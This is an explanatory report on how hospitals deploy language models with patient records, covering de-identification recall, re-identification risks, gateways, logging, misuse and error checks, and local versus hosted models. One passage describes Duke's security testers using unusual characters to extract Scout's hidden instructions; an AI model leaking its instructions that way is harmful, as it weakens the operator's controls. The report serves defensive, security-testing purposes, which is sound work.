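Privacy Filter's fall from 98% to about 30% is probably partly because it defines identifying details more narrowly than HIPAA does. It labels eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses and account numbers, and OpenAI trained it to focus on what identifies a private person. It has no label for hospitals, and OpenAI's definition of a private date may leave out many admission and test dates, all of which Safe Harbor covers. In Burkin's discharge summaries, 96% of what Privacy Filter removed was identifying, which is consistent with a narrower definition.

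A hospital would still leak those details if it used the model as released. Privacy Filter found 79.5% of the personal details in a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, and 96.0% after OpenAI trained it further on a tenth of that set's training examples. A hospital might get a similar gain by training the model on its own annotated notes. OpenAI advises users in medicine to test the model on their own text and keep human review, and says the model does not guarantee anonymity.

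#### Commercial services

There are reasons to be cautious about the John Snow Labs comparison besides the company's interest in the result. Its annotators started from markings made by deep-learning models, which could favour the company's own product if it uses similar models. The company's 2023 test ranked Amazon's service above Microsoft's, and its 2025 test reversed the order, though with a different Microsoft product. The cloud services also process the original note, so a hospital that removes identifiers with one of them, or with a hosted language model, needs a BAA for that service too. Running the removal step on the hospital's own machines avoids this.

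#### Results from another hospital's notes

Tools often do worse on unfamiliar notes. TIDE 2.0 found 79% of hospital names at Stanford but only 39% in the other institution's notes. An older rule-based tool from PhysioNet found 97.3% of identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes, which its developers had used to build it. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Medical Ontology Extension from Clinical Notes* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool found 24% in 100 notes from a large American hospital. That study also counted details such as professions, so unfamiliar notes explain only part of the difference.

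Tools with high recall can also remove much that isn't identifying. In Burkin's nursing notes, Philter found 91.5% of identifiers, but only about 7% of what it removed was identifying. Diseases named after people are often removed by mistake, and a summary of a patient with Crohn's disease is of little use if the software has removed "Crohn" as a person's name. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) reports that Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, removed 39.6% of such terms in a synthetic test, and OpenMed removed 61.9%.

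Combining different detectors helps more than asking one model to check itself. In Burkin's development tests, a language model found 95.6% of identifiers, a trained classifier found 87.0%, and together they found 98.7%, though precision fell from 88% to 57%. When he asked the language model to review its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements that used several models or several passes, and none scored higher overall than one pass with good instructions.

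### What 99% recall means for a whole note

A note is clean only if the software finds every identifier in it. If recall is *r*, the note has *n* identifiers and the misses are independent, then:

chance that the note comes out clean = *r*ⁿ

A tool with 99% recall removes all the identifiers from a 20-identifier note about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The table uses identifier counts close to those in the studies. The Stanford notes had about 7 identifiers each, the notes from the other institution about 21, and the Texas cancer notes about 55.

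| Recall | 7 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 55 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 58% |
| 96% | 75% | 44% | 11% |
| 90% | 48% | 12% | 0.3% |

If a research group sends 50,000 notes that each contained 20 identifiers, removing identifiers with 99% recall leaves at least one in about 9,100 of the notes. The group would need recall of about 99.7% to remove every identifier from 95% of the notes.

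Misses are not really independent, because software that fails to recognise an unusual surname once may miss it every time it appears. The same number of misses then affects fewer notes. With 20 identifiers per note and 99% recall, the share of notes with no misses can range from 80%, if no note has more than one miss, to 99%, if the software misses everything in a few notes and nothing in the rest. The 82% figure is close to the worst case for the number of affected notes. But a patient whose name is left in one note ten times is worse off than each of ten patients who have one date left in theirs.

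Tools may also miss identifiers more often for some patients than for others. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and that it may be more likely to miss names poorly represented in its training data. Palacios and colleagues could not check whether recall differed between groups of patients. A hospital should include uncommon and regional names when it tests a tool.

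The test can be small. If a person checks 300 identifiers in the hospital's own notes and the software has missed none, the true miss rate is probably below 1%. Those 300 should come from many patients and departments, because misses cluster. Most identifiers are dates (72% in the Texas notes), so the hospital should also count names separately, because good results on dates could hide poor results on names.

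### When the story identifies the patient

Removing every identifier still leaves the clinical details, which can single out a patient with a rare disease. Safe Harbor lets the hospital keep a patient's state, sex, age and diagnosis. Suppose a disease affects one in 100,000 people in a state of six million, so 60 people have it, about 30 of them women. If the women's ages are spread evenly over 60 years, a 34-year-old woman with the disease has a 61% chance of being the only woman of her age in the state who has it.

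Biographical details narrow down who the patient could be faster. The overdose note might record that the woman drove the town's school bus and took the tablets the day after a court convicted her son. These details include no names, dates or numbers, but a local newspaper may have printed all of them. If the hospital knows that they would identify her, the note doesn't meet Safe Harbor. An expert could require the hospital to remove them, but software that looks for names and numbers will normally leave them in.

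In a 2013 study cited by Palacios and colleagues, Latanya Sweeney used news reports to identify patients in Washington State's hospital data. She matched 35 of 81 patients named in the news to their records, which had no names or addresses but listed the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending doctor.

Sweeney's method required someone to compare stories with records. Language models could greatly reduce that work, since they can read both the note and the news. Palacios and colleagues also cite DIRI, a 2024 study in which John Morris and colleagues used language models to try to re-identify patients from notes that software had already cleaned. Palacios and colleagues take the study as evidence that even strong de-identification leaves notes vulnerable. A provider's reviewer has little reason to look for patients' identities, though one who lived in the same town might recognise the bus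 driver without trying. The greater danger is a thief who copies many notes and can run a model over all of them.

De-identification also doesn't stop an attacker from working out whether a patient's note was in a model's training data. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified MIMIC discharge summaries to assign diagnosis codes, then tested whether an attacker could tell these notes from others. The attack scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. The attacker must already have the patient's note, so the attack doesn't identify the patient in an anonymous record. The attack matters to a group that plans to publish a model trained on, for example, patients who have harmed themselves, because knowing that a patient's note was in the training data would reveal the self-harm.

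### Tasks that need the missing details

Removing identifiers reduces the harm if provider staff read a note, but it does not stop the content filter from blocking the note, because an account of an assault still triggers the filter without names. It also does not satisfy PhysioNet, which requires zero retention for MIMIC even though the records are already de-identified.

Some work also depends on identifying details. Researchers need a shared identifier to link one patient's records from two hospitals. Keyed substitutes can provide one if both hospitals use the same key, but anyone who obtains that key can link the records too. It is safer to link the records inside the hospitals first and de-identify them afterwards.

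Moving all of a patient's dates by the same amount keeps the time between visits but breaks the connection with the calendar. A study of whether overdoses rose during a heatwave, or fell after a change in prescribing rules, would give wrong answers if each patient's dates had moved by a different amount. The hospital could instead use the original record to replace each date with a label such as "before the change". Removing place names can also remove information a study needs. In Huang and colleagues' study of incarceration, the name of a county jail could be the only evidence that a patient had been jailed, and a de-identification tool might well remove it. Replacing the name with "a jail" would keep the evidence without the location, but someone has to write that rule before the software runs.

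## Hospital gateways and locally run models

Rules for removing identifiers protect patients only if they are applied to every request. If each research group in a hospital writes its own connection to a provider, one group may skip the step and another may run an old version of the software. A gateway gives all the groups a single route to the models. It also lets the hospital keep its own record of what staff send, which matters more once the provider stops keeping one.

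### How a request passes through a gateway

Suppose the doctor with the overdose note opens a summary tool from the patient's chart. The hospital's sign-in system confirms who she is, and the gateway checks which models her role or project may use. The gateway removes identifiers if the project's rules call for that. It then adds the key the provider expects, which the doctor never handles and so can't leak, and sends the request over a private connection. When the completion comes back, the gateway logs the exchange and passes the text to her screen.

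In January 2024, Stanford Medicine launched Secure GPT, a web page where staff could put PHI into GPT-4. Researchers wanted to run their own programs over large sets of notes, so Stanford later added a direct connection. *Development of secure infrastructure for advancing generative artificial intelligence research in healthcare* (Ng, Helzer and colleagues, 2025) describes this connection. A group gets access only after an institutional review board has approved its study. Stanford gave the first group its own instance of Azure's OpenAI service, with a private address and a key stored in a digital vault. Requests travel to Microsoft's cloud over a private line instead of the public internet. Each instance starts with a limit of 3,000 tokens a minute, enough for about one long clinic note, and the group can ask for more.

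Separate instances also mean that if Azure's abuse detection blocks one group's instance, the others may be able to keep working. But the board approves a study only once, and after that the lead researcher is responsible for how the team uses the connection.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secure GPT later grew to 18 models from five developers. Staff still had to copy text out of the chart, so Stanford built ChatEHR, which works inside the record system and loads the patient's history automatically. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that one gateway on Stanford's own servers handles authorisation, routing and logging for every model behind it. In the first three months after ChatEHR's general release, 1,075 trained users opened 23,000 sessions. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* now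 attributes 60% of use to automated connections and 40% to the chat window, so much of the traffic starts without a clinician typing a question.

A gateway can hide details that researchers need. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, the lung-disease researchers requested "gpt-4o" through Stanford's gateways and could not tell which version of the model had answered. They report BAAs with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the gateways sent the OpenAI and Anthropic requests to Microsoft and Amazon, whose contracts would normally apply instead. The researchers reached Google's Gemini directly, so the gateways could not log those requests.

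### Designs at other hospitals

Boston Children's Hospital launched InternalGPT, a staff chatbot on Azure, in late 2023. Staff sign in with their hospital account and must be on the hospital's private network. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* reports that 2,149 of about 15,800 employees asked for access over 14 months, and that 1,134 of them used it. The hospital stores the conversations in an encrypted database, and the researchers state that Azure does not retain them. Microsoft stored prompts for up to 30 days by default at the time, so this is true only if the hospital had an approved exemption, which the platform description does not mention.

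Duke University's health system has published the most detailed account. Its tool, Scout, answers questions about one patient's record and links each claim to the source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users in 11 months, covering 37,002 patient records. Before Duke opened Scout to all its doctors, its security office spent about three months trying to break it. Testers could not pull data from one patient's record into another's, but they found that an early version relied entirely on the record system to check which patients a user could see. They also used unusual characters to extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than its developers intended. The developers fixed both problems before the wider release.

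In Imperial's secure data environment, researchers use GPT-4, with the custom moderation setting, on de-identified notes without taking the notes out of the closed system. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, junior doctors would have signed eight of nine test summaries, five of them after minor changes. With only nine cases, the true share they would refuse could be from 2% to 43%.

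A hospital can also restrict what staff use the gateway for. Dana-Farber, a cancer institute in Boston, allowed staff to use its private chatbot for research and administration but banned its use in direct clinical care.

### Who reads the hospital's logs

Once the provider stops storing prompts, the hospital's log may be the only record of staff prompts and model responses. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends logging the prompt, raw output, time, token count and model version in tamper-evident storage. The hospital also needs to know the user, patient and project to investigate misuse. Duke's security office wanted people outside the Scout team to be able to verify the audit log, so the team began copying prompts and responses into the health system's protected store for security records.

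By contrast, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) deliberately kept no prompts or responses from its own platform, Versa, after a session ended, and arranged for its model vendors to keep none either. A thief who broke into Versa would find no archive, but UCSF would also have no text to check if a colleague suspected a researcher of reading a neighbour's history, and it would struggle to answer a provider's warning about abuse. UCSF now has a different arrangement for its chat users. According to UCSF's *ChatGPT/ Large Language Models (LLM)/ Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the university intends ChatGPT Enterprise to replace Versa Chat, so the controls there will depend more on OpenAI's product.

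A compromise is to delete the text early and keep the rest of the log for longer. Redox, a company that connects health-data systems, permanently deletes PHI from its AI assistants' logs after 60 days, limits access to authorised staff and audits each use, according to its *AI security and governance*. The 60-day limit is company policy, not a legal standard. A hospital's own limit should depend on how long its investigations take and whether the law requires it to keep some records for longer.

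Whatever the limit, the log is a new store of PHI. It may be easier for a thief to use than the chart, because the prompts contain what clinicians thought important and the completions summarise it. Hospitals that keep monitoring data for Anthropic's or OpenAI's new systems have the same problem. The log belongs in the hospital's security risk analysis, and a court could demand it as it could a provider's log.

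Different readers need different parts of the log. Security staff can look for a stolen key using times, volumes and network addresses, without clinical text. A privacy officer needs to open the text when there is reason to suspect someone read a record improperly. Clinicians who check accuracy need the note and the answer but not the name of the colleague who asked.

Staff have privacy interests too, since a prompt can reveal that a doctor was unsure of a common dose. Duke's users agree that the hospital will log their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development, and that it may contact them about studies. When Duke's researchers had a model sort 46,485 different prompts by purpose, they gave it the prompt text but not the chart, the answer or the user's identity. A hospital that wants staff to use the model honestly should also tell them whether managers can see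 the logs. Doctors who fear that their questions will count against them may use personal accounts instead, which the hospital can't monitor.

### Checks that replace the provider's

A provider's reviewers look for misuse of the service and would not normally notice a summary that contradicts the patient's chart. A hospital that builds its own checks has to screen for misuse and can also test outputs for accuracy.

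#### Finding misuse

Reading a random sample of sessions is a poor way to find rare misuse. If a staff member has five improper sessions, a 1% sample has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 41%. Comparing every request with the study's patient list would catch all five, if the list is correct and each request includes the patient's number. For ordinary care, the hospital can check whether the user had any role in treating the patient.

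Harmful text is harder to define, so the hospital needs a classifier. On Azure, it can store the labels that the content filter attaches in annotate-only mode. For other models, it can run a classifier on its own computers. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* names two products, Nvidia NeMo and Guardrails AI, that enforce a hospital's rules on prompts and outputs. The usefulness of a classifier depends on how often it raises false alarms. Llama Guard 3 blocked 7.4% of harmless exam questions. At that rate, it would have flagged about 6,000 of Duke's tasks, or 18 a day, and psychiatric notes would probably raise the number. Reviewers could manage 18 labels a day, but blocking the text instead would recreate the problem that led the hospital to disable the provider's filter.

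A low spending limit restricts how much a thief can use a stolen key, and a sudden rise in use is a warning sign. Boston Children's capped each user at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens a month. About 59 people reached the cap a total of 75 times, and the hospital raised it for those who reached it regularly. Several others told the researchers they worried about running out, so a low cap can discourage legitimate work. If each project has its own key, the hospital can set a cap that suits the task and cancel one key without interrupting everyone else.

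#### Finding wrong answers

A hospital can run its own groundedness checks. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that splits a summary into single claims and tests each against the patient's record, with rules for numbers, negation and the order of events. The checker doesn't use a second language model, which could introduce its own hallucinations.

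Shah and colleagues measured errors in Stanford's daily use of ChatEHR. They took a 10% sample of conversations from its first three months, which contained 719 summaries, and used software to check whether the record supported each claim. The average summary had 0.73 claims with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half the summaries had at most one claim of either kind. If the sample was typical, the roughly 7,100 summaries from those months contained about 16,600 unsupported claims. In an earlier pilot, most errors concerned the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

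Users report few of these errors. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback, and a third of it was negative. Patients can't be relied on to report them either. Duke's health policy institute, Duke-Margolis (2026), points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals but seldom know when a clinical AI tool contributed to it.

In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task in Scout found that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write doses could spot the mistake. No wrong dose reached a chart, but Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose, first for that task and later for all users.

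Duke requires more evidence as more people rely on a saved prompt. A doctor can use her own prompt if she checks each answer. Before a group of about six to 20 people can share a prompt, a team must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety. Hospital-wide approval also requires continuing automated checks. Only two of 752 saved prompts had received hospital-wide approval by August 2026. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

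Clinicians can't review every case, so a hospital may want software to choose which ones they see. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested this with a small model that diagnosed patients on local computers. After each diagnosis, the same model was given only the test results and history, without its earlier reasoning, and scored whether they were enough to support a diagnosis. On 551 acute cases, the model was right 84% of the time. In the half with the highest scores, it was right 98.9% of the time, so clinicians who reviewed only the other half would have seen 85 of its 88 errors.

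The method failed on harder cases from many specialties, where the model was right less than half the time and the researchers' safety test sent every case to a clinician. A hospital would need to run such a test on its own patients before letting anyone skip a review. Qiu and colleagues studied diagnosis, so their figures don't apply to summaries.

### Running the model on hospital hardware

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no records to a model provider, so it doesn't need to consider the provider's data storage, staff access or exposure to court orders. It also loses the provider's content filter and abuse monitoring. Nobody outside the hospital will warn it about a stolen password, so it can detect misuse only by checking its own logs.

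The lung-disease study is the best direct comparison of accuracy, because the researchers ran hosted and local models on the same notes. They took the latest clinic note of 100 patients and asked ten yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient had been in hospital for a breathing problem. Three lung specialists answered separately, then agreed on the correct answers. The researchers ran each question ten times. The table gives recall and precision for the "yes" answers.

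| Model | Where it ran | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Hospital hardware | 97.5% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| o1 | Hosted | 97.3% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| o3-mini | Hosted | 97.2% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Hospital hardware | 97.0% | 96.5% | 94.4% |
| o1-mini | Hosted | 96.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hosted | 95.5% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 95.5% | 90.3% | 95.7% |
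| GPT-4 | Hosted | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hosted | 94.2% | 87.5% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hosted | 92.0% | 79.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Hosted | 90.6% | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hosted | 70.2% | 93.8% | 53.5% |

The specialists averaged 96.2% when working alone, which probably overstates their performance because they also set the correct answers. The two local models' scores showed no statistically significant difference from those of the specialists or the best hosted models. OpenAI released both local models as open-weight models in August 2025. The larger ran on two Nvidia H100 processors, and the smaller needs only one.

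The comparison has limits. The researchers tested the hosted models in early 2025, and hosted and local models have both improved since. They refined the questions with GPT-4o, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, including the two local ones. The notes came from one clinic. When the researchers asked the local models to choose among seven categories of lung disease, accuracy fell to 91.1% for the larger and 88.0% for the smaller. They didn't give the hosted models that task, so the study supports local models for yes-or-no questions but doesn't show how the two kinds compare on harder ones.

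#### Cost and upkeep

Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a local model for its whole staff. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. The model is Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open-weight model, and it runs on a $400,000 server that is also used for other work. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run smaller models for less than $50,000.

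Whether that saves money depends on how much the models are used. Over an assumed four-year lifetime, the Saint-Luc server costs $100,000 a year before electricity and staff. Stanford was paying about $18,000 a year for the models behind ChatEHR's chat window. Duke's spending in the weeks around Scout's launch would come to about $540,000 a year, or roughly $160,000 after later price cuts. A server could pay for itself only at roughly Duke's volume, and it might not handle the load. Scout's tasks typically used several hundred thousand tokens each, whereas Saint-Luc allows at most 50,000 characters of the hospital's own clinical documents in a prompt.

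Local hosting also leaves the hospital with work that a provider would otherwise do. Saint-Luc tests each new model on medical exam questions and its own tasks, then has selected clinicians try it before releasing it to everyone else. The hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was a medical device made for in-house use. The record system limits what each user can see, and separate software allocates capacity. Users rated only 5.8% of answers during the pilot, and feedback fell further in routine use, so Griot and colleagues recommend adding automated monitoring.

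### Settings for three projects

Suppose a hospital with a gateway and one modest server plans three projects. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each, using Azure's names for the hosted settings.

| Setting | Extracting data from psychiatric notes | Staff chatbot | Assistant for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Open-weight model on the hospital's server | Hosted models through the gateway | Hosted model with its own key |
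| Content filter | No blocking | Threshold at High; annotate-only for a few services | Annotate-only for patients' messages; default blocking for replies |
| Provider's monitoring | None | Modified abuse monitoring | Modified abuse monitoring |
| Identifiers | Study codes in place of names and numbers | Kept where the task needs them | Name and record number left out |
| Hospital's own checks | Hand-labelled sample | Access checks and sampled review | Crisis alerts to staff on duty |

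#### Extracting data from psychiatric notes

A research group wants to ask ten yes-or-no questions about each of 50,000 old notes. Local models matched the hosted ones on this kind of task. At one or two seconds a question, the work would take six to 12 days even if the server handled one question at a time. Because the model answers only "yes" or "no", a blocking filter would add almost no protection. The researchers don't need names, so the hospital should use software to replace them with codes, even though the notes stay in the building. Any identifier the software misses will then reach only people the hospital has already authorised.

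Psychiatric notes differ from lung notes, so the group should label a few hundred by hand and check recall for each question before running the rest. If the local model does badly, the group can use a hosted one instead, with conversation storage turned off, content filters set to annotate-only mode, and modified abuse monitoring in place.

#### A chatbot for staff

Thousands of people will use the chatbot for tasks nobody can list in advance, so a choice of strong hosted models is more useful here than it would be for a single fixed task. Staff will paste in records from every department, which is a good reason to end the provider's human review if the hospital has people to read its own logs. A hospital without them would do better to keep the provider's review, if its contracts and promises to patients allow it.

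A filter threshold of High should let most clinical text through while still blocking the worst requests a thief might make. Psychiatry, child protection and the sexual assault service can have a separate deployment in annotate-only mode. Attack detection stays on in every deployment. A doctor drafting a letter needs the patient's real details, but the gateway can mask those details for administrative work.

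#### An assistant for patients

The third project lets patients ask about their own care. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a similar tool, MedEduChat, which explains prostate cancer treatment using the patient's own record. Fifteen patients and three clinicians tried it, and the patients' confidence about their health rose. Some patients asked questions outside the tool's subject, and some topics were emotionally difficult. A psychiatric service should expect far more off-topic questions and emotionally difficult topics.

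As with any chatbot for patients, the filter should label patients' messages and let them through, but keep blocking turned on for the replies. A hosted model is the safer choice unless the hospital has tested a local one for this use, because small open-weight models vary widely in how often they give harmful medical answers. The assistant can explain a treatment without knowing the patient's name, and the hospital's software can add the name on screen.

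The provider's reviewers can't be expected to reach a suicidal patient in time, so patients lose little protection when the hospital ends that review, but the hospital then has to watch for danger itself. A self-harm label should alert a trained person who can contact the patient within minutes, at any hour. Requiring patients to sign in and limiting how much each can send would deter strangers from using the assistant for other purposes. If the hospital can't staff the alerts overnight, it should restrict the assistant to subjects such as appointments and test preparation, and show the emergency number on every screen.
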